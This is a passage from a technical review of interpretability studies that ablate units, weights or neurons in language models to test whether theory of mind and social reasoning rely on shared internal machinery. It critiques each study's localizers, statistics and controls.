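Unlike a probe, ablation can show what a model needs for a task. If one agent-binding representation serves every social task, disabling it should harm all of those tasks and mostly spare questions about objects. Most studies of theory of mind choose which units to disable with a localizer, a set of target and control stories that call for different kinds of thinking, and select the units that respond more to the target stories.

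### How a localizer works

Neuroscientists use localizers to find a region in each person's brain by what it responds to rather than by its anatomy. Saxe and Kanwisher's contrast between false beliefs and outdated photographs became a standard localizer. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) applied the procedure to language models, starting with language.

They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 invented words. At the last token of each text, they recorded the output of every layer. A unit is one number in one layer's output, so a Llama-3-8B model, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector, has 131,072 units. For every unit $i$ they then computed a t-value, which compares its activation on the target texts ($T$) with its activation on the control texts ($C$):

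$$t_i = \frac{\bar a_i^{\,T} - \bar a_i^{\,C}}{\sqrt{s_T^2/n_T + s_C^2/n_C}}$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average activation, $s$ is the standard deviation and $n$ is the number of texts. A large positive $t$ means the unit is reliably more active on the target texts. The researchers ranked the units by $t$ and set the top 1% (about 1,300 in Llama-3-8B) to zero while testing the model. They did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen units. Disabling any 1,300 units may do some harm, so the result suggests a special role for the top-ranked units only if disabling them does more harm than disabling the random ones.

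The number of stories strongly affects which units rank in the top 1%. Suppose a unit averages 0.9 on false-belief stories and 0.5 on photograph stories, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on both. Its t-value is 1.8 with 10 stories of each kind and 5.7 with 100. Some units will always make up the top 1%, even if the model doesn't really respond differently to the two kinds of story. With 10 stories of each kind, chance alone gives 1% of units a t-value above about 2.55, so units that differ only by luck could easily outrank this one.

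### Clear results for language, mixed ones for theory of mind

Disabling the language units severely impaired all ten models. Disabling even 0.125% of the units lowered scores on three language benchmarks by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool" when 1% of its language units were disabled, but finished the sentence normally when 1% of random units were disabled.

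To find theory-of-mind units, AlKhamissi and colleagues used 10 false-belief stories and 10 photograph stories from brain research, and averaged activations over all tokens instead of using only the last token's. They tested ten instruction-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ToMi, a benchmark about people moving objects between containers. Disabling the chosen units harmed performance more than disabling random units did in four models, and made no clear difference in the other six. The paper reports a highly significant effect for the four as a group, but the researchers appear to have chosen those four after seeing the results, and a group chosen that way will tend to show an effect.

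AlKhamissi and colleagues also point out that damage to the language areas of the brain can leave a person's theory of mind largely intact, whereas a model without its language units can't do any task given in words. A fall in a model's theory-of-mind score therefore means little unless its general language ability survives.

### Units chosen with arithmetic did more harm

In a larger study involving two of the same researchers, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) examined 11 language models and 5 vision-language models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They again used 10 false-belief and 10 photograph stories. They tested theory of mind only in the language models, using three benchmarks: 231 false-belief questions from ToMi; 686 from OpenToM, which has more elaborate stories; and 642 from FanToM,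 in which characters join and leave a conversation. The vision-language models took only benchmarks that combine images with mathematics or other reasoning.

The researchers disabled the 1% of units with the highest t-values, then the 1% with the lowest, then 15 random sets of the same size. Disabling the units with the highest t-values, which should matter most for theory of mind, did not do significantly more harm than disabling the controls.

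They also chose units by contrasting sums on numbers from 100 to 200 with sums on numbers from 1 to 20. In people, a contrast between hard and easy problems picks out the multiple demand network, a set of brain regions that respond more strongly as almost any task gets harder. On all three false-belief benchmarks, disabling the arithmetic units lowered accuracy more than disabling the units chosen with belief stories.

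The arithmetic result is consistent with theory of mind relying on general-purpose machinery. But the arithmetic localizer used 100 problems per side and the belief localizer only 10 stories, so the arithmetic ranking was much less noisy. The paper also does not report how much ablating the belief units harms mathematics, which would be needed to show a double dissociation.

One of the controls is also flawed, because Jamaa and colleagues treat the units with the lowest t-values as the least involved in the task. A t-value can be negative, and a unit at −6 distinguishes beliefs from photographs just as reliably as a unit at +6, but by being less active for beliefs. A network can store information by lowering a unit's activity as easily as by raising it, so the lowest units may be just as important as the highest. This could explain why disabling them also did harm, and why disabling them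 did significantly more harm than disabling the top units on a mathematics benchmark. The flaw doesn't vindicate the belief localizer, though, because disabling the top units did not clearly do more harm than disabling random ones either.

### Four localizers and 1,400 stories

Tsvilodub and colleagues suspected that ten stories on each side of the comparison were too few, so they had GPT-5 write 100 new items for each type of story, modelled on materials that had worked in brain imaging. This gave them 1,400 items in four suites.

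| Suite | Target items | Control items | Number (target / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentBeliefs | A character has a false belief, or wants something other than what happens | Outdated photographs or signs; descriptions of people; descriptions of things; hidden physical causes | 200 / 400 |
| CommunicativeIntent | Someone makes a deceptive or ironic remark | Someone makes a literal or irrelevant remark | 200 / 200 |
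| GameBeliefs | Why a player in a game about money made a choice | How much money the player ends up with | 100 / 100 |
| MoralIntent | Someone knowingly harms another person | Someone's decision accidentally harms that same person | 100 / 100 |

They recorded activations at the last token before the answer. They ranked the units that differed significantly between target and control by the absolute size of $t$, and selected the top ones, up to 1% of the model's units. Strongly negative values therefore counted as much as strongly positive ones. As control units, they used an equal number with t-values closest to zero.

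For some localizers they added a stricter rule, which compares every type of target story with every type of control story and keeps the lowest result:

$$m_i = \min_{j,k}\; t_i(T_j, C_k)$$

The LatentBeliefs suite has two types of target and four types of control, which gives eight comparisons. A unit that responds to any mention of a person might score well against stories about physical causes, but it should score badly against descriptions of people, so the strict rule should exclude it. However, the procedure, as the paper describes it, then ranks units by the absolute value of $m_i$. A unit with +3 in seven comparisons and −8 in the eighth would have an $m_i$ of −8 and rank high, even though it fails the rule. Unless the significance test removed such units, the strict localizers could include units that the rule should exclude.

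The researchers used eight localizers: one for each of the four suites, one for all four combined, and three strict versions. They applied each localizer to 20 models from the Llama, Qwen, Falcon and Gemma families. They then tested each model on two benchmarks of general language ability and on 19 to 24 datasets on theory of mind and pragmatics, all of which the intact model could answer above chance. They made six predictions that, if all confirmed, would support shared machinery for theory of mind and pragmatics. The estimates below combine all models and localizers, and higher numbers mean more harm.

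| Prediction | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling the chosen units harms theory of mind | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| It harms theory of mind more than disabling the controls does | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| It harms pragmatics | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| It harms pragmatics more than disabling the controls does | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| It does not harm general language ability | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
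| It harms pragmatics more than general language ability | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

Tsvilodub and colleagues count the first five predictions as supported and the last as unsupported. They call the overall evidence for shared machinery suggestive.

The effects specific to the chosen units are small. If the estimates are in log-odds, as is normal for this type of regression, a harm of 0.25 would lower a theory-of-mind score of 70% to about 64.5%. Disabling the control units, which showed no preference for social stories, would lower it to about 66%. That is roughly three quarters of the damage, so the chosen units account for little more than one percentage point of extra harm.

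The fifth prediction also has weaker support than it seems. It passes because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes 0.25, the harm to theory of mind. With only two language benchmarks, the study could not show that the ablation left general language ability intact. The failure of the sixth prediction points to the same uncertainty.

### The economic games and the intentions

The combined estimates hide large differences between the localizers. In this table, "extra harm" means harm beyond that of the controls, and the brackets show 95% intervals.

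| Localizer | Harm to theory of mind | Extra harm to theory of mind | Extra harm to pragmatics | Harm to general language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameBeliefs | 0.59 | 0.49 (0.36 to 0.61) | 0.50 (0.39 to 0.63) | 0.36 (0.06 to 0.64) |
| LatentBeliefs | 0.34 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.40) | 0.22 (0.09 to 0.34) | 0.20 (−0.10 to 0.50) |
| LatentBeliefs, strict | 0.26 | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.27) | 0.15 (0.02 to 0.28) | 0.18 (−0.12 to 0.47) |
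| All suites | 0.22 | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.08) | 0.05 (−0.07 to 0.17) | 0.10 (−0.19 to 0.40) |
| MoralIntent | 0.19 | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.02) | −0.08 (−0.20 to 0.05) | 0.08 (−0.22 to 0.38) |
| CommunicativeIntent | 0.14 | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.08) | −0.05 (−0.18 to 0.07) | 0.03 (−0.26 to 0.32) |
| LatentBeliefs and CommunicativeIntent, strict | 0.14 | −0.04 (−0.17 to 0.09) | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.03) | 0.04 (−0.26 to 0.33) |
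| CommunicativeIntent, strict | 0.08 | −0.12 (−0.24 to 0.02) | −0.13 (−0.26 to −0.01) | 0.03 (−0.27 to 0.33) |

Ablating the selected units does more harm than ablating controls only for the belief localizer and the economic-game localizer, GameBeliefs, and GameBeliefs accounts for most of the average effect. Without it, the extra harm to theory of mind averages about 0.01 over the other seven localizers. The overall finding therefore depends on GameBeliefs, which is also the only localizer whose ablation clearly harmed general language ability.

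GameBeliefs may have picked out units that respond to wording or grammar rather than to beliefs. Its target and control items use the same story and differ only in the question, which is normally good design. But in the paper's example, the belief item ends "Ben evidently believes that" and the outcome item ends "Ben will now have". Because the researchers recorded activations at the last token, units that respond to the word "that", or that prepare the model to produce a clause rather than a sum of money, would also get large t-values. Disabling such units could well damage a model's grammar.

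The belief localizer gives better evidence. Ablating the units it picks out causes extra harm of 0.27 without a clear loss of general language ability, and its questions end in many different ways. Under the strict rule, the extra harm falls to 0.14, although a direct comparison found no clear difference between the two rules.

Ablating the units picked out by the two intention localizers, CommunicativeIntent and MoralIntent, did no more harm than the control ablations. For the strict version of CommunicativeIntent, the controls harmed pragmatics slightly more. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this suite's failure puzzling because understanding irony and deceit is part of pragmatics.

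The format of the questions may again be responsible. Every item in the CommunicativeIntent suite asks whether a remark was literal, deceitful, ironic or meaningless. The right answer is "deceitful" or "ironic" for all target items and "literal" or "meaningless" for all controls. Units that prepare the answer word would therefore separate the two groups perfectly without helping to infer intent. The chosen units do cluster in the last layers, where a model selects its output, while those from LatentBeliefs lie in the middle and later layers. If CommunicativeIntent mostly found units that prepare answer words, its failure is weak evidence about how models infer intentions.

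The study's own data could provide a better test. Some of its datasets mainly concern intentions, such as Social IQa, which asks about people's motives and reactions, and others mainly concern beliefs. If ablating the units found by the intention localizers did most harm on questions about intentions, and ablating those found by the belief localizers did most harm on questions about beliefs, this double dissociation would favour separate circuits. The reported estimates cannot reveal such a pattern because they average over all the theory-of-mind datasets.

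### Harm to questions about boxes

Tsvilodub and colleagues gave 13 of the models two further tests to find out whether the chosen units serve only social reasoning. The entity-tracking test had 670 questions about which object is in which box, and the analogy test had the models match word pairs and short stories.

The ablations hurt entity tracking about as much as theory of mind and pragmatics. According to the paper's appendix, entity tracking was hurt most for the majority of localizers, including LatentBeliefs and GameBeliefs. Analogies were hurt less or showed a different pattern.

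This fits a general binding device better than a record reserved for agents, which should have spared the boxes.

But damage that made every difficult task harder would also lower the scores on both. The smaller effect on analogies is only weak evidence against completely general damage, because tasks with different starting accuracy don't lose points at the same rate. Ablating units also can't show whether boxes and beliefs share a subspace. A direct test would use the same directions to swap the codes for two characters in one run and for two boxes in another.

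These tests cover characters and objects in a text but not the model's own mental states, although the usual definition of theory of mind includes attributing mental states to oneself. Researchers could disable the belief units and check whether this affects the model's answers about Anna differently from its claims about its own beliefs.

### Why the two studies disagree

Jamaa and colleagues found no special role for units chosen with belief stories, while Tsvilodub and colleagues found a modest one. The two studies' methods differ at almost every step.

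| | Jamaa and colleagues | Tsvilodub and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Belief localizer | 10 target and 10 control stories | 200 target and 400 control stories |
| Activation recorded | Average over all tokens | Last token before the answer |
| Chosen units | Highest t-values | Largest t-values in either direction, if significant |
| Control units | Lowest t-values; random units | T-values closest to zero |
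| Tests | Three false-belief benchmarks | 19 to 24 datasets that the intact model answers above chance |
| Answer | A letter the model generates | The option the model finds most probable |
| Models | 11, instruction-tuned | 20, with and without instruction tuning |

The number of stories is probably the most important difference, since with only 10 per condition, many of the units are selected by chance. Noise also carries over from one layer to the next, because each layer adds to the values already in the residual stream. A unit that stands out by chance at layer 10 will often stand out at layers 11 and 12 too, so a single chance difference can fill several places in the top 1%.

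Averaging over tokens makes the problem worse. In the stories that Prakash and colleagues traced, the information about a belief is located at a few tokens. If a unit's activation differs by 1 at a single token in a story of 80 tokens, its average differs by only 0.0125. Recording activations at the last token avoids this, but those activations also reflect the end of the question and the coming answer. The units picked out this way are therefore more reliable but not necessarily more social.

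The answer format also matters. An ablated model that has to generate an option's letter can fail because it no longer connects letters with options, even if it can still predict where Anna will look. Comparing the probabilities of the answers themselves avoids this problem.

The control units with strongly negative t-values may well be important themselves, which makes it harder for the top units to stand out, while those with t-values near zero may be unusually unimportant, which makes it easier. Tsvilodub and colleagues did not compare their chosen units with random ones, and they matched the controls to the chosen units in number but not in layer or typical size.

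The results may also conflict less than they seem to. If the true effect is a few percentage points and varies between models, as the original study's four successes out of ten suggest, a test on 11 models could easily miss it. Researchers could check whether the number of stories matters by repeatedly drawing 10 stories a side from the LatentBeliefs suite and keeping the rest of the experiment unchanged. If the extra harm disappeared, the number of stories would explain much of the disagreement.

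### Disturbing a few thousandths of a percent of the weights

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, disturbed a model's weights, the fixed numbers it learns in training, instead of its activations. To choose them, they measured how strongly each weight $\theta_i$ affects the model's error $\ell$ on $n$ false-belief problems and their control versions:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

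The higher a weight's $F_i$, the more a small change to it would alter the error. The researchers selected the weights with the highest values in each matrix and excluded any that also mattered for predicting ordinary web text. They set the remaining selected weights to the average of the other weights in the same matrix. They tried shares of up to 0.005% of the weights and reported the one that lowered theory-of-mind scores most, so the reported losses are the largest of about 25 attempts. In the Llama models, the selected share ranged from 0.0002% to 0.005%. Even 0.001% of a model with 8 billion weights is 80,000 weights.

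Average scores fell in all 14 models that use rotary position embedding, a common way to encode word positions in a transformer. Llama-3-8B dropped from 61.7% to 49.0%, and Qwen2.5-7B from 66.9% to 43.4%. The smallest drop was in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 38.3% to 38.1%. Random changes of the same kind had no such effect.

The scores combine two false-belief tasks with six control versions in which the character is not mistaken, for example because someone has told the character what is in the bag. Averaged over the 14 models, accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points on the false-belief tasks and by about 13 on the controls. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy on one false-belief task rose from 18.5% to 54.5%. The weights therefore lack the specificity to false beliefs that a circuit for belief would require.

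The models also became worse at repeating a passage word for word, especially a long one, and most of them lost accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning in 57 subjects. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, changed only marginally in some models but rose by about 21% in Llama-3-8B, from 6.14 to 7.46, although Wu and colleagues describe the effect in general as marginal.

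The researchers trace the damage to the models' handling of position. Rotary embedding splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates them. At position $p$, it rotates pair $m$ by the angle

$$\theta(p,m) = p \cdot b^{-2m/d}$$

where $b$ is a large constant (50,000 in the paper) and $d$ is the length of the vector. When a head compares a query with a key, the result depends on the distance between the two tokens, because only the difference between their angles matters. Pairs with a high $m$ rotate slowly. The strongest activations concentrate in a few of these pairs, and the disturbed weights mostly affected the same ones.

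This in turn disturbed attention. Many heads place most of their attention on the first token of a text when nothing else is relevant, a pattern called an attention sink. The disturbance increased the average angle between this token's key and the queries from 66.5 to 69.2 degrees. In one layer, more than 30% of the attention sinks shifted, although the paper counts any change above 0.01 as a shift. Attention that had gone to the first token then went to other tokens, such as commas.

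The average score of Jamba-1.5-Mini, which does not use rotary embedding, rose from 61.8% to 63.4%. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it, since Jamba is a single model and differs from the others in many ways besides how it handles position.

*npj Artificial Intelligence* published a version of the study in August 2025. In a Stevens Institute of Technology news release about it, one of the researchers suggests that models form internal beliefs using their patterns for tracking positions and relationships between words. The results support a weaker claim, that models need working attention to answer questions about beliefs. A lookback would fail if its attention head could no longer find the right token, but so would copying a passage. The study found weights that many tasks need, and it gives no reason to think that social tasks share anything beyond that.

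### What zeroing does to a model

Setting the control units to zero in these studies does so much harm partly because zero is often an unnatural value. Suppose a unit is always close to 5, at 5.3 for a story about a belief and 4.7 for one about a photograph. The difference of 0.6 carries the information about the type of story, but setting the unit to zero moves it by about 5, to a value that later layers have never received. The model may then fail because of the strange input, even if it did not use that difference.

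Zeroing also affects the units that researchers leave alone. Before each step, models such as Llama and Qwen divide the vector $x$ by its overall size:

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

If one unit in a vector of 100 numbers is 30 and all the others are 1 or −1, root-mean-square normalization divides each number by about 3.16. Setting the large unit to zero lowers the divisor to about 1, so all the other units reach the next step more than three times as large as before. The damage depends on the size of the disabled unit, whether or not that unit has anything to do with beliefs.

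Mean ablation avoids most of this by replacing a unit's value with its average instead of zero. In the example, the unit would stay at 5 for both kinds of story, so the model would lose the difference between them without receiving a strange value. The average has to cover both target and control stories, because an average over belief stories alone would set the unit to 5.3 and make every story look like one about a belief. Averages can still combine into a vector that no real text produces. Copying the values from a randomly chosen story keeps the combination realistic and makes the ablation very similar to an interchange intervention.

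Tsvilodub and colleagues list zeroing among their study's limitations. Wu and colleagues used an average of weights rather than of activations. Since the weights in a matrix usually average close to zero, their method resembles zeroing more than mean ablation.

Ablation can also understate a unit's importance, because later layers can compensate. Suppose two attention heads retrieve Anna's belief, and each adds 3 to the score of "drawer", while the score of "box" is 2. If a researcher disables either head, "drawer" still wins by 3 to 2, and the head appears to have no effect. Disabling both makes "box" win, which shows that the model needs at least one of them. In the residual stream, zeroing a unit at one layer removes what earlier layers wrote there, but a later layer can write the same information again or read it from another token. The negative results, including those for the intention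 localizers, are therefore weaker evidence that the ablated units are unimportant.

The most serious problem is that the method ablates single units, while information usually lies along directions spread over many of them. If a direction's weights follow a bell curve over the 4,096 units in a layer, the 1% of units with the largest weights account for only about 8% of its squared length. Even if a localizer found exactly these units, ablating them would leave most of the signal in that layer intact and damage every other direction that uses them. An agent-binding representation spread out in this way could survive the ablation, and performance on unrelated tasks could drop.

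Ablating directions can have a much sharper effect, as when Steele, Wen and Han removed the belief router from OLMo-2-7B. Nobody has reported the same experiment with directions learned from knowledge, intention or perspective questions. The localizer suites already contain enough stories for it, and the questions about boxes could serve as a control.

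## How far the important neurons overlap between tasks

If two tasks share machinery, the neurons that matter most for one should often matter for the other. One way to test this is to list the most important neurons for each task and count how many appear on both lists. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) did this for 46 tasks, nine of them social. Unlike the localizer studies, it ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the answer.

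### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the MLP neurons at once. Measuring them exactly with interchange interventions would take a separate run for each neuron on every example, and the models in this study have 1.3 to 2.5 million MLP neurons each.

It uses pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different right answers. If Ali just won a competition, he feels joyful, and if he just lost it, he feels sad. Each neuron $i$ then gets the score

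$$s_i = \left(z_i^{\text{orig}} - z_i^{\text{alt}}\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

where $z_i^{\text{orig}}$ and $z_i^{\text{alt}}$ are the neuron's activations on the original and the altered prompt. $L$ is the logit difference, the amount by which the model scores "joyful" above "sad" before it converts scores into probabilities. The last factor, the gradient, is the rate at which $L$ changes as the neuron's activation changes.

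Suppose one neuron's activation is 2.0 when Ali wins and 0.5 when he loses, and raising it by 1 would raise the logit difference by 0.2. Its score is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. Another neuron's activations are 4.0 and 1.0, but raising it by 1 would add only 0.01, so its score is 3 × 0.01 = 0.03. The second neuron's activation differs more between the two prompts, but the first ranks higher because its change has a larger effect on the logit difference.

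The estimate assumes that the logit difference keeps changing at the same rate throughout the exchange. If it instead changes by $4t - 2t^2$ when a fraction $t$ of the exchange is complete, the initial rate gives an estimate of 4, but the full effect is only 2. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the error to this kind of curvature.

The errors can be large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared estimated and exact effects for connections between components and found a fairly weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$). *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation in one model that controls robots, and warns that the method's reliability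 depends on the model.

Han and colleagues cite the method's strong results on a benchmark for interpretability methods. They also ablated the neurons it selected, which tests each list as a whole but not the ranking within it. Random errors in the ranking would mostly lower the overlap between tasks, because they would put different irrelevant neurons on each list. But if the method overestimates the same few neurons in every task, unrelated tasks will look more alike.

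### Counting shared neurons

For each task, Han and colleagues took the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the highest positive scores. They measured the overlap between the lists $A$ and $B$ of two tasks with the Jaccard index, the number of shared neurons divided by the number of neurons on either list:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two tasks have ten important neurons each and share two of them, the two lists contain 18 different neurons, so the overlap index is 2/18, or 11%. The index is lower than the share of each list that also appears in the other, which here is 20%.

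The smallest model in the study, Mistral-Small-24B, has about 1.31 million MLP neurons, so each list has 1,311. Two tasks with an overlap of 12.9% would share 300 neurons, and two with an overlap of 3.0% would share about 76. Two random lists would share one or two neurons, an overlap of about 0.05%. Even 3.0% is about 60 times the overlap expected by chance, but random lists are a weak baseline because some neurons probably matter for answering almost any question.

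### Forty-six tasks in six models

The tasks cover four domains, with 8 on language (such as making a verb agree with its subject), 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 on physical reasoning (such as whether an object floats) and 9 on social reasoning. The six models have 24 to 123 billion parameters and come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. For each model, Han and colleagues kept only the tasks where it answered both versions correctly in at least 60% of the pairs (guessing would give 25%), and they analysed only the pairs it got right.

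Tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average, and tasks in different domains by 3.0%. The difference appeared in all six models. The researchers also used an algorithm to sort the tasks into four groups by their overlap alone. The groups closely matched the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Because the researchers fixed the number of groups at four, this analysis could not show whether the social tasks divide further.

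The researchers then ablated the neurons from one task's list while the model worked on another task. They replaced each neuron's value with the one it would have had on the altered version of the question, rather than with zero. In an emotion question, for example, the model might read that Ali won, while the neurons important for a different task took their values from the version in which he lost. If accuracy fell, those neurons carried information that the emotion question also needed.

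| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |
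| All | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 points | 2.5 points |

The overall averages mostly reflect results on arithmetic, logic and code. The 20 formal tasks form 190 of the 290 pairs within domains, while the nine social tasks form only 36. Without the formal tasks, the average loss within a domain falls from 25.9 points to about 14.

Social reasoning has the weakest evidence of the four domains. The important neurons for its tasks overlap least with one another, although still significantly more than with those for other tasks (p = 0.017). Ablating social neurons lowered scores by 7.9 points on social tasks and 2.0 on others, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.074). The comparison in the other direction, in which ablating neurons from other domains lowered social scores by 3.7 points, is not significant either (p = 0.146). With only nine tasks, a real difference could easily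 miss significance. When Han and colleagues instead replaced neurons with their average values in Qwen2.5-32B, the difference was significant but small, with drops of 1.9 points against 0.6.

The separation between domains also depends on how many neurons one counts. The last column of the table below shows the overlap expected between two random lists of that many neurons.

| Neurons counted for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Expected by chance |
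|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

Han and colleagues conclude that the most important neurons are the most specialised, and that longer lists of important neurons add weaker ones that many tasks use. Those weaker neurons matter collectively. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 5% of neurons for a task lowered scores on tasks in other domains by 16.6 points, compared with 2.0 for the top 0.1%. The domains therefore have specialised neurons but also share a good deal of machinery. An agent-binding representation could be in either the specialised or the shared part.

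### The nine social tasks

The social domain is broader than theory of mind, and covers the four abilities thinly.

| What the task asks | Original and altered version | Nearest of the four abilities |
|---|---|---|
| What someone believes | Ali, in the bakery, sees the candle inside / outside | Belief, though nobody's belief changes |
| What someone wants | Ali goes to the gym / library every day | Intention reading |
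| A basic emotion | Ali has just won / lost | None |
| A social emotion | Ali praises / shames Wei in class | None |
| An emotion, after two solved examples | Nobody comes to Mei's party / Mei sees the northern lights | None |
| Helping or coercing | Ali makes Wei feel worse / better | None |
| Boss or subordinate | Ali gives orders to / gets orders from Wei | None |
| Appropriate or inappropriate | Luca opens a sibling's package / gives a friend space | None |
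| Moral or immoral | Ali lets a colleague take the blame / refuses to cover for a friend | None |

None of the tasks include questions about whether someone knows a fact or what someone can see, and no character receives new evidence that would change an earlier belief. Perspective taking appears only as a premise of the belief task, as it does in most of the transfer experiments.

The belief task has no false beliefs. If Ali sees the candle inside the bakery, the candle is there and Ali believes it is, so a model could answer correctly by tracking the candle and ignoring Ali. The goal task is also easier than working out why Ben moved the key, since a model can answer by associating "gym" with "exercise".

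Han and colleagues report the average overlap among the social tasks but give no figure for any single pair, so it is unknown how many neurons the belief and goal tasks share. The average would be 8.6% if all 36 pairs overlapped by about that much. It would also be 8.6% if the overlap were 40% among the three emotion tasks, between the two tasks on norms, and between the two on relationships, but only 3.5% for each of the other 31 pairs. In that case, the belief task would share hardly more with the goal task than an average social task shares with arithmetic or physics.

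Even if every pair overlapped by 8.6%, each social task would share only about 16% of its listed neurons with another. The social tasks can form a domain that differs from physics and arithmetic without sharing one circuit. If belief questions and goal questions had separate circuits but shared a few neurons that respond to words about people, the study would still find a social domain.

The prompt pairs also limit which neurons the method can find. Attribution patching gives a high score only to neurons whose activation differs between the original and the altered prompt. In most of the social pairs, the people and their roles stay the same and only the event or a detail of it changes. A neuron that recorded only that the question is about Ali would have the same activation in both versions, so its score would be zero. The method can find neurons that carry what Ali saw or how he feels,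 but it almost entirely misses neurons that record which person each fact belongs to. The boss question is a partial exception, because its altered version reverses who gives the orders.

The story of the key and the version with Anna and Ben swapped would make a better pair. Neurons that scored high on it would have to respond to the link between a person and a fact. Han and colleagues' procedure would work unchanged on such pairs, as long as the two names have the same number of tokens.

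### GPT-2 and similar wording

Tasks in the same domain use similar words, so they might share neurons for vocabulary rather than for reasoning. Han and colleagues checked this in two ways.

The researchers first ran the analysis on GPT-2-small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters that can't do most of the tasks. It got both versions right in 77% of the language pairs but only 9% of the social ones, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it tended to favour the same answer in both versions. The important neurons still overlapped more between tasks in the same domain than between tasks in different domains, but the effect was much weaker than in the large models. Without the language tasks it almost disappeared, and overlap within domains was 1.57 times the overlap across domains (p = 0.05). The researchers conclude that the separation depends on the model being able to solve the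 tasks.

This is good evidence that the prompts alone don't produce the result. It is less clear that the large models' social neurons do social reasoning. The changed detail mostly didn't affect GPT-2's answers, so there was little for attribution patching to detect. A model that only associated "won" with "joyful" and "gym" with "exercise" would respond to the changed detail, and might also produce a social group.

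The second check compared the overlap in neurons with the similarity of the prompts. The researchers regrouped the tasks by four measures of similarity in wording or meaning.

| Basis for grouping the tasks | Agreement with the four domains (adjusted Rand index) | Domain effect on neuron overlap after allowing for this similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap in neurons | 0.78 | – |
| Similarity of whole sentences (SBERT) | 0.39 | 0.14 |
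| Average word meanings (GloVe) | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Shared vocabulary (TF-IDF) | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's own input vectors | 0.04 | 0.42 |

Neuron overlap recovered the domains much better than any of these measures. In a regression that controlled for similarity, belonging to the same domain still predicted overlap, and each coefficient in the last column is significant. However, the effect is by far the smallest with SBERT, which represents whole sentences and recovered the domains best of the four measures. A better measure of similarity might reduce the effect further.

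Han and colleagues measured overlap using activations at the last token before the answer, where the model is choosing between words such as "joyful" and "sad". Tasks with related answer words could share neurons just because those neurons make the same words more likely. The format of the prompts may have a similar effect. The tasks on belief, helping and rank all ask "Do you think that…" and offer two statements, while three of the other social tasks first give two solved examples, as do seven of the nine physical tasks. Comparing social tasks that share a format but test different abilities, or that test the same ability in different formats, would show how much of the overlap comes from the format.

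### What the method cannot see

The analysis covers only MLP neurons at the last token. If a model retrieves Carla's belief through lookbacks, as Prakash and colleagues found, the analysis leaves out the attention heads that match her code with the code stored at "coffee", and any neurons that help form the codes earlier in the text. The MLP neurons at the last token receive what the heads have already retrieved.

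The results are therefore compatible with a general binding mechanism that feeds task-specific readouts. Han and colleagues would still find separate domains if attention heads did the binding for every domain and separate groups of neurons did the readout, and probably also if each domain bound its own facts.

Research on whole circuits suggests that leaving out attention heads matters. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) reports circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five of the tasks test the form of language, such as agreement, and five test its use, such as recalling a capital city. Every circuit included every MLP layer, and almost all the connections shared by all ten circuits ran from one MLP layer to another. The connections that differ between tasks must therefore involve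 attention heads more often than the shared ones do.

### How much unrelated tasks overlap

An overlap of 8.6% among social tasks is hard to interpret without a comparison. Hanna and colleagues provide one for other tasks, but they left out theory of mind because models of this size generally do poorly on social reasoning. They ranked connections using a more accurate form of attribution patching, which measures the gradient at several points between the two prompts. Each circuit was the smallest set of top-ranked connections that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance when every other connection carried values from the altered prompt. Han and colleagues did not run this kind of test, so their lists contain neurons that the model uses for a task but may not contain enough of them to perform it.

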